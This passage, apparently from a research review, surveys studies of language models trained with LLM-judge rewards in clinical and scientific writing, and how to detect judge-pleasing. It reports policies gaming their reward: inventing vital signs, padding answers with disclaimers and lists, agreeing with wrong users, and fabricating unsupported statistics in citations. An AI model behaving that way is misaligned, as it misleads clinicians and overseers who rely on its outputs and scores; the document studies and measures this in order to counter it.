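| 32 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.663 / 0.659 | 0.839 / 0.831 |
| 64 | 15.1% / 2.1% | 0.589 / 0.666 | 0.860 / 0.846 |
| 128 | 19.8% / 1.0% | 0.563 / 0.658 | 0.875 / 0.852 |

With labels from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The original judge's score nevertheless rose at every stage, and no problem was visible after 32 updates. With labels from the envelope, the final share was 1.0% and final quality was 0.658. The quality difference between the two versions was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150).

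The size of the rise in invented vital signs is much less certain than its direction. One of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 affected notes, and the interval around 19.8% extends from 4.7% to 42.2%. The envelope prevented harm but did not detectably improve quality, which was 0.658 compared with 0.651 for the untrained model. The original judge's score still rose by 0.022, so anyone relying on that score would have reported an improvement that Terra could not detect.

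The rewritten rubrics help explain the difference. In the first run, even the rubric based on base-model notes included a warning against inventing vital signs. But it generally limited a section with a false claim to 1 point out of 2, and it gave 0 to a note with no vital signs. If nobody mentioned vital signs during a visit, a note with invented numbers could therefore still score higher than one that honestly left them out. The rubric based on envelope notes gave any invented set of numbers 0. A rubric had to both identify the error and penalize it enough to remove the reward for it.

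Terra both labelled the notes and graded the results, so a mistake it makes consistently would affect both the labels and the grades. Its counts of invented numbers are probably more trustworthy than its quality ratings, because a number either appears in the transcript or does not.

Most of the improvement here seems to have come from the trial run. When Dandapanthula and colleagues took the eight notes for labelling straight from the trial model, without reweighting, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, and quality was 0.680. The figures at that stage were 4 notes and 0.666 with the envelope, and 29 notes and 0.589 with base-model labels. The trial-model and envelope methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common. Reweighting had a clear advantage in a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, where labels from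 the trial model fixed the worst error but mostly missed the other three.

An earlier version of the experiment used a larger writer and judge from the Qwen2.5 family, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. Training on the unrevised judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.81% to 22.12%. Revising the judge with base-model notes lowered that share only to 17.38%, while revising the judge with envelope notes lowered it to 0.19%. This was a single run, but with 1,600 notes per version. Because the reference model was different, the pattern is less likely to be specific to Terra. Mahmoud and colleagues also saw wrongly credited criteria become more common during medical training runs.

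A second test dealt with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered general-knowledge questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the right one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed the judge to reward agreement. With only two possible outputs, they could calculate the tilt without a training run. The model's error rate started at 3.1% and rose to 6.4%, 12.6%, 37.7% and 89.5% at β = 1, 2, 4 and 8. At β = 4, correcting the judge on 256 answers from the base model lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, while correcting it on 256 answers from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%. Because the researchers built in the judge's flaw and computed the outcome from the tilt formula, the test confirms the arithmetic of finding rare errors but is not evidence of how often real judges have them.

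### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

If training enlarges some errors and leaves others alone, a judge's overall accuracy may be a weak guide to its value as a reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this by varying how they asked a judge for scores. They trained two small policies with GRPO, using the medical questions and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues and the parallel science set, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the results. They measured accuracy by comparing the judges' scores with the consensus of three large models.

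One experiment compared yes/no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

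Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to fewer ties. Yes/no verdicts often give several answers to a question the same total, which leaves GRPO less to learn from. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Training can therefore gain more from a slightly inaccurate judge that separates the answers than from an accurate one that scores them equally. Fewer ties cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ratings also reduced ties for Qwen2.5-3B, whose training mostly did not benefit.

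The evidence that ratings are better in general is weak. They did better in 10 of 16 comparisons overall, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 23% of the time. On HealthBench the differences were at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two accuracy figures also measure slightly different things, because a rating gets partial credit for being close.

Accuracy and usefulness did go together when the judge marked all criteria in one call instead of one at a time. The single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policy was better in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, and tied pairs rose from 26% to 64% with one of the policies in science. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight.

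In all these comparisons, a "better policy" is one that GPT-OSS-120B scored higher. That model was also one of the three that defined accuracy, and it belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, the training judge with which ratings did so well. Finer marks may have taught the policies more about medicine and science, or more about what that family of models scores highly, and none of the study's measurements can distinguish between the two.

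## How is a second-judge check built, and what have published checks found?

An evaluator can look for judge-mimicry by giving the same texts to a judge from another developer and seeing how much of the improvement remains. The check is inexpensive because it needs no further training and no clinicians. Several groups have published versions of it, but these differ considerably, and some could not have detected judge-mimicry.

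### Building the check

The evaluator starts with prompts that were not used in training, such as 500 doctor-patient conversations. The base model and the trained policy each write one note per conversation, and both judges grade the same 1,000 saved notes. If the second judge graded newly written notes instead, any difference in results could come from the notes rather than the judge.

The two judges use the same instructions, rubric and scale, so that only the judge differs. Comparing their scores tests for marking errors (S − R). To find what the rubric leaves out (R − Q), the evaluator also needs judgments made without a rubric.

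Choosing an outside judge from another developer reduces the risk of self-preference and shared habits, although such judges can still make the same mistakes. The outside judge must also be able to recognise quality. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on a software toolkit for rubric marking, compared three judges with reference labels for chatbot conversations. Agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano and about 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a judge like that Llama model found no gain in a trained policy, the result would not be evidence of whether the policy had improved.

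The evaluator should repeat the comparison at several checkpoints, because quality can rise and then fall. An evaluator who compares only the first and last versions might see a small gain and miss a much better version halfway through training.

Finally, the result needs a margin of error. Each conversation has one note from each model, so the evaluator can calculate the score difference between the two notes for each conversation, then resample the conversations many times to get an interval. This interval accounts for chance in which conversations were in the test, but only repeated training runs can show how much the result varies by chance in training.

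### The share of the gain retained

A simple summary is the outside judge's gain divided by the training judge's gain. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the outside judge's rises from 0.48 to 0.54, the gains are 0.20 and 0.06, so the outside judge's gain is 30% of the training judge's.

The conclusion that 30% of the improvement was real and 70% was mimicry holds only if both judges used the scale in the same way and the outside judge's own bias stayed constant. An outside judge that spreads the same notes over half the range would show only 50% of the gain, even if the gain were entirely real.

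Two judges can score on very different scales. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same research reports, written by three commercial systems in answer to 65 questions about AI research. Gemini gave OpenAI's system 0.771 and Grok 0.618, a lead of 0.153. Claude gave them 0.620 and 0.579, a lead of 0.041. The retained share was therefore 27%, even though the experiment involved no training. Both leads are uncertain, but a retained share of 30% after training would clearly not be enough to prove judge-mimicry.

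A second experiment in the same paper allows a rough comparison between gains that were optimised for the training judge and gains that were not. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, following written instructions. A revising model used Gemini 3 Flash's marks to improve a one-line instruction, and the reviews' score under Gemini rose from 0.47 to 0.85. When GPT-5.4-mini marked newly written reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, which is 42% of the gain under Gemini. Instructions that experts had prepared without this feedback loop scored 0.82 under Gemini and 0.78 under GPT-5.4-mini. They beat the one-line instruction by 0.35 under Gemini and by 0.20 under GPT-5.4-mini, which is 57% of the gain under Gemini.

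Most of the shrinkage also occurred with instructions that had not gone through Gemini's feedback. Only the difference between 42% and 57% might reflect mimicry, and with ten papers it could easily be chance. Without the experts' instructions for comparison, one might have blamed mimicry for the whole 58% loss.

Pairwise win rates avoid part of the scale problem. The judge sees the base model's note and the trained policy's note for the same conversation, in both orders, and picks the better one. A 50% win rate means no preference for any judge, so if the trained notes win 80% of comparisons under the training judge and 58% under the outside judge, the two figures are in the same unit. An evaluator who already has scores can also count how often the trained note scored higher, which doesn't change if a judge stretches or compresses the scale.

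A win rate does not measure the size of an improvement. A policy that adds one mildly pleasing heading to every note could win every comparison. An erratic judge also pulls the win rate towards 50%, even when the gain is real. For both reasons, it is best to report win rates and score differences together.

### A smaller gain on new texts

Rao and Callison-Burch also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the training judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score Gemini gave rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, 59% as large.

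The base model and the trained policy wrote new answers for the second judge, so the smaller gain could come from the judge or from the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this and call the check inconclusive. Even if the two judges agreed perfectly, the gain would likely be smaller, because the researchers had evaluated ten checkpoints on the 81 prompts and picked the one with the highest score. That score was probably raised in part by luck in the checkpoint's original answers, which would not carry over to new ones.

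The sample was also too small to establish whether there was a gain. The reported effect size was 0.13, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.35, which corresponds to a change of between about −0.016 and 0.062 on the rubric scale. The share of the gain retained could therefore be anything from below zero to well over 100%. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.023 would require roughly 460 prompts.

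One reason for caution about the training judge's figure is that, by a rough sorting, criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. This pattern may reflect the task, which was to follow instructions, many of them about form, but it would be more worrying in a clinical note.

### Judges that agree about untrained text

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed physicians' rubrics for health conversations into 29 reusable criteria. They used the relevant criteria as a reward for training Qwen3 models and as extra prompt instructions for models they did not train. To test whether their results depended on the judge, they had GPT-4.1 and o3 mark the same saved answers with the same physician-written rubrics. The table gives the gain from adding the criteria to the prompt and the share of the gain under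 GPT-4.1 that remained when o3 marked the answers.

| Quality | Gain under GPT-4.1 | Gain under o3 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.042 | 0.038 | 89% |
| Context awareness | 0.272 | 0.267 | 98% |
| Instruction following | 0.039 | 0.034 | 89% |
| Completeness | 0.020 | 0.026 | 126% |
| Communication | 0.110 | 0.121 | 110% |

The agreement is close, and the researchers followed the most important rule by keeping the answers fixed. But GPT-5 wrote all the answers, one set with the criteria in its prompt and one without. The researchers did not include the trained Qwen3 models in the swap, so it could not show whether training had taught those models to please a judge. OpenAI also developed both judges and GPT-5, so a preference shared by its models would not show up in the table. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues conclude that the gains are less likely to reflect one judge's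 preferences. That is reasonable for the prompted answers, but it does not extend to their reinforcement learning results.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) gave the outside judges no rubric. Their policy rewrote search queries for general-knowledge questions, so the study does not cover medical or scientific prose, but its design is instructive. One reward measured only whether the search found the answer. Another added a judge's marks on a rubric derived from experts' explanations. To compare the trained policies, the researchers had a separate, unchanged model write an answer from the passages that each query found. Two outside judges, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, could see the correct answer and rated the model's answer from 1 to 10.

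A policy that had only learned to write queries that score well on the rubric would gain little here, because the judges did not receive the queries. With three passages per question, adding the rubric at its lowest weight raised the average rating, rescaled to 0–1, from 0.637 to 0.648 under OpenCompass and from 0.850 to 0.863 under Mistral-7B. The gains were nearly equal, although the two judges' averages differed by more than 0.2. Both judges ranked the search-only reward below all three versions that included the rubric, but they differed on which of the three was best.

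The judges' ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of about 0.12, which Bansal and colleagues take as evidence that the judges were scoring independently. Most of that figure comes from the difference in scale, because two judges whose averages are 0.21 apart must have an average standard deviation of at least 0.106 even if they rank every answer identically. The search results are stronger evidence of a real gain because they don't depend on a judge. The search found the answer in its top three passages for 74.0% of questions with the rubric and 71.9% without it.

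### Asking the outside judge the right question

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search medical guidelines and research abstracts, write a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, and then answer an exam-style question. After training it on example answers, they compared two rewards. The first, "outcome-only" reward required only a correct final answer. The second also required every claim in the summary to cite a passage that supported it. The training judge for the second reward was DeBERTa, a small model that the researchers had trained to estimate whether one text follows from another.

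GPT-5.5 evaluated the results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the evaluation with the same instructions. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or are not supported by the passages they cite.

| Training | Correct answers | Fabrication, GPT-5.5 | Fabrication, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
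| Reward that also checks citations | 75.1% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Outcome-only training made the answers more accurate and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. In one example, the model correctly recommended the diabetes drug empagliflozin, but its summary gave the drug's reduction in major cardiovascular events in a trial as 38%. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model had not retrieved the trial report and cited no source for the number.

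The outcome-only reward came from an answer key, so a judge's taste did not cause this failure. The reward did not depend on sound evidence, so the model learned to answer from memory and write the justification afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The replacement lowered accuracy by only 5.2 percentage points for the model trained on outcomes alone, compared with 16.6 points for the model whose training also checked citations.

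Even a judge from another developer could have missed the problem if it had reported only an overall score. GPT-5.5 also rated each answer from 0 to 5 on five qualities. With outcome-only training, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 even though the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, because the ratings for correctness, relevance and consistency rose.

Gemini found slightly more fabrication than GPT-5.5 in all eight systems compared, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. This is consistent with a fixed difference in strictness and leaves the comparison between rewards unchanged. Because both are outside judges, their agreement can't be used to calculate what share of the gain was retained, but it makes it unlikely that the drop to 4.7% is specific to how DeBERTa or GPT-5.5 judges claims. Physicians who checked 300 claims found a similar difference between the two rewards, 29.9%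 against 5.2%. The researchers had deliberately over-sampled suspect claims, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the result than of its exact size.

### When the two curves separate

Most of these studies compare finished models, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked two judges' scores during training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, in separate runs on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers to questions from separate tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. They used Claude only for these periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

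If one judge always scores 10 points higher than the other, their curves stay 10 points apart throughout training. Judge-mimicry makes the training judge's bias grow, so the curves separate. But the gap also widens when the writing really improves and the outside judge uses a narrower range of marks. A fall in the outside judge's curve while the training judge's curve rises is stronger evidence of mimicry, because neither a fixed bias nor a compressed scale can produce it.

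With the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar divergence in their medical training runs.

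Claude's own errors may also have changed as the writing changed, for instance if it gave lower marks for a harmless new habit. Yang, Guo and colleagues admit that the curves cannot rule this out, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists that met criteria about structure but added little content. Every late science answer hit the length limit. Claude's lower marks therefore seem justified.

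They also measured the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the outside judge rejects. For the same model, it averaged 40.4% in medicine over steps 400 to 600. The opposite error, in which only the outside judge accepts a criterion, never exceeded 3.1% in the answers from step 600. Inconsistent judging would have produced disagreements in both directions, so the imbalance shows that GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, was giving credit too easily.

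### Does hiding criteria help, or only slow training down?

*Rubric Dropout* is named after its remedy, which hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest. The software scores all 16 answers to a question on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy list is no longer rewarded for it at every step, because many steps leave out the criterion "well-organized".

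Suppose one answer beats another by 3 points on the full rubric. If half the criteria are hidden at random, its average lead falls to 1.5 points, regardless of which criteria produced it. If the lead comes from a single 3-point criterion, it will be either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If it comes from three 1-point criteria, the standard deviation is only about 0.87. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which cancels the halving but not the difference in reliability. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for leads that rest on few criteria than for leads spread across many. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

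The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in percentage points. Each cell lists the result without dropout, then with about 30% of the criteria hidden, then with about 50% hidden.

| Test and model size | Outside judge's score | Gap between judges | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.3 / 38.7 / 38.4 | 40.4 / 38.9 / 37.2 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 43.2 / 44.4 | 47.1 / 45.9 / 41.2 |
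| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 50.7 / 52.5 | 57.6 / 53.2 / 55.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.2 / 29.9 / 29.5 | 37.3 / 29.8 / 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.6 / 40.1 / 43.2 | 46.7 / 40.3 / 43.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 45.2 / 43.9 | 48.3 / 45.4 / 44.1 |

Dropout lowered the overclaim fraction in all six settings and narrowed the gap in five. In the sixth, the smallest model in medicine, the gap widened slightly. Dropout helped much more in science than in medicine, where hiding half the criteria narrowed the 8B model's gap by only 1.9 points.

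A narrower gap is an improvement only if the outside judge's score rises. For the 8B model in medicine, the training judge's score (Claude's score plus the gap) is 68.5 both without dropout and with half the criteria hidden. The gap therefore narrowed entirely because Claude's score rose, and GPT-4o-mini's scores alone would have shown no difference between the two policies. For the 4B model with 30% hidden, the gap narrowed by 3.7 points, but 3.0 of these came from a lower score by the training judge.

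Several results suggest that dropout did not help simply by slowing training and giving the policy less time to go wrong. Policies trained with dropout scored about as well on the full training rubric as the others. The 8B model in medicine, for example, scored 97.6% with dropout and 98.0% without. Their best scores under Claude were also about the same, and the curves separated only after the peak. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training questions.

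They also compared policies with equal overclaim fractions, which should have equal quality if dropout only delays the same decline. After the first pass through the questions, the policy trained with half the criteria hidden scored higher under Claude at every matched overclaim fraction in medicine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. In science it scored higher at nearly every matched fraction, by 1.6 points on average. This suggests that dropout changes what the policy learns as well as how fast it deteriorates. However, there was only one training run per condition, and several of these differences are small enough to be luck.

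Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8B model's score as judged by Claude fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

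Rubrics often contain several criteria that measure nearly the same thing, so hiding one can leave another that rewards the same habit. If two such criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a group, which raised the outside judge's score further in both subjects and at every model size.

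The gains were largest for criteria that require knowledge of the particular case. By step 600, with half the criteria hidden, the 8B model's pass rate, as judged by Claude, rose from 31.3% to 44.0% on criteria about the context of a medical question, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% on criteria about communication. Claude applied physicians' rubrics, so this is evidence that the content improved by those rubrics' standards.

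## What happened when outside judges re-marked medical training runs?

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI reported the most direct published test of judge-pleasing in medical text. They trained a small model twice, once with a weak judge and once with a stronger one, and had three outside judges re-mark its answers with the same rubrics throughout training. For the stronger judge's medical run, they also asked the outside judges which answers were better overall, without showing them the rubric. The outside judges strongly favoured the trained model when they used the rubric, but favoured the model from before training when they didn't.

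### The four runs

Four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and the model wrote 16 answers per question. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. The questions and their model-written rubrics came from a public collection called RubricHub. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, judged them in the other. All other settings were the same, including a penalty for drifting from the base model and a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer.

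The outside judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with this panel on the base model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, wrongly passed 10.3%, and wrongly failed 6.8%. By the panel's marks, the base model met only about a quarter of the criteria. Out of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would therefore pass roughly 18 that the base model's answers met and 10 that they did not. Despite the 82.9% agreement, about a third of its passes were false before training began.

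### How much of the new credit was false?

Mahmoud and colleagues measure false credit with an *exploitation rate*. They take the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculate what share, by weight, all three outside judges reject.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks why a blood test shows mild anaemia, and the rubric has five criteria. The last column gives the number of outside judges who accept the later checkpoint's answer.

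| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier | Training judge, later | Outside judges accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that pregnancy dilutes the blood | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Names iron deficiency as a common cause | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three symptoms to report | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Advises her to talk to her midwife or doctor | 2 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
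| Says when to repeat the blood test | 3 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a combined weight of 12. The first, which has a weight of 5, is the only one that all three outside judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. A majority vote would also reject the third, raising the rate to 67%. The training judge's score for the answer has risen from 12% to 82%.

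In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate (the share of false credit among the policy's new points) rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies wrote better answers by the panel's marks, but in both runs the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

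The rate excludes criteria credited earlier in training, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the whole score was false. Late in training, the policy may have few criteria left to gain, so a small amount of false credit can produce a high rate.

The rate also depends on the panel being right. Medical experts had marked answers to 100 questions criterion by criterion, which gave about 3,200 verdicts to compare the judges against. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal importance and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. This confirms that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge, though by a modest margin.

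They also make the 15–21% for GPT-OSS-120B harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on what human experts would find. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion is stricter than a majority vote, but all three can still reject an answer that an expert would accept. The experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models under different rubrics, so their marks test the panel's general ability more than its accuracy on these runs.

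### How the training judge went wrong

For each credit that the panel unanimously rejected, GPT-5.4 read all four judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had wrongly given the credit. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into the three types of marking error described earlier. Each type also has a second form. A judge may accept two symptoms when a criterion asks for three, credit a recommendation that lacks the required reason, or accept a related concept in place of the required one. For example, one RubricHub criterion requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than the red cells do during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. A judge makes the last of these errors if it accepts the statement that the body makes more blood to supply the placenta.

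GPT-5.4's instructions presupposed that the training judge was wrong, so this analysis could not reveal cases where the panel had been too strict. But it does explain how false credit can grow without flattery or elaborate formatting. When a policy mentions more topics, a lenient judge has more chances to find something close enough.

### The HealthBench scores

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested both medical runs on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 marked the answers using physicians' rubrics. The table gives the scores in percent.

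| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the model's score from GPT-4.1 peaked at step 200 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but it works out to 19% from their published scores. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge kept 97% of its gain. GPT-4.1 and both training judges are OpenAI models, but any preferences they share would more likely have hidden the decline than caused it. Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, saw a similar peak and decline when they trained a newer model on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

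Even after the decline, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 6.3 points above the base model. By this measure, the second half of training with the weak judge brought no further improvement, but it did not erase all of the earlier gain.

### What the policy's own probabilities can reveal

Re-marking every checkpoint with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, that needs no outside judge. It measures how far the policy, given only the question, has adopted the kind of answer it would write if it could also see the rubric.

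The researchers first give the current policy the question, with the rubric as hidden instructions, and have it write an answer. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to this answer, once with the rubric and once with the question alone. If the averages are −0.7 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −1.1 − (−0.7) = −0.4. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.9 while the other stays at −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2. Tokens in a rubric-guided answer have then become, on average, about 22% more probable when the policy sees only the question.

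This works only if the rubric-guided answers remain good throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel mark them in the two GPT-4o-mini runs. In medicine, the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. The base model scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria, so it could already write answers that met most of the rubric but lacked information about which points the rubric listed.

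Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero at step 250, where Mahmoud and colleagues also place the panel's peak. Their table gives the panel's score as 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350, so the peak is a plateau, and an exact match on one step means little. Still, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 percentage points for any of the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training judge's score.

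Length alone does not explain these results. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B, yet it was with GPT-4o-mini that the gap stopped narrowing and began to widen.

Developers can use the gap to see when further training has stopped bringing the policy closer to the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric is worth following, because the rubric defines the target. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the gap, the panel's score and the training judge's score all peaked near the end of training, so a developer relying on any of the three would have stopped there. The final medical checkpoint from that run lost to the base model when the panel judged without a rubric.

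### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared that final checkpoint with the base model on 500 medical questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged each pair of answers with the rubric. They also judged each pair without the rubric, with the answers shown in both orders, rating five qualities and then the answer as a whole from 1 to 7. Because the same models judged both with and without the rubric, one model family's preferences cannot easily explain why the results differ.

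The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it. The published counts give slightly different percentages for the 432 questions where a majority vote produced a winner both times: 86.3% for the trained model with the rubric and 82.2% for the base model without it. The headline figures probably combine the three judges' verdicts in another way. Both calculations show a large reversal. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of the 432 questions, and the opposite happened on only eight.

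The table gives the average ratings without the rubric. Its last column comes from a repetition of the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
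| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the correctness scale, a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the 0.85-point drop corresponds to roughly one more wrong claim per answer. All three judges rated the trained model higher on completeness and lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. On questions where both majority votes had a winner, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time when judging with the rubric and the base model 57% of the time when judging without it. Answers had also grown less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub.

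Overall ratings still fell after training with a better judge, but by less. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone, since the ratings it gave in the three-judge comparison fell by 0.94, almost the same as the 0.95 here. Even in science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons on overall quality.

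Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the marking error, S − R. The conflict between the two kinds of judging is about R − Q, the difference between what the rubric rewards and what makes an answer good.

### What the rubric paid for

About nine tenths of the weight in these rubrics goes to criteria that check whether an answer contains something. Mahmoud and colleagues call these *presence-based*, and they call the few that check correctness or forbid something *absence-based*. During the GPT-OSS-120B medical run, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

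The individual categories differ widely:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Nothing forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
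| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |

The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can add to almost any answer. After weighting, the extra disclaimers raised the rubric score by about 2.9 points out of 100. The policy also broke more prohibitions, such as the one against inventing eligibility criteria, but this lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

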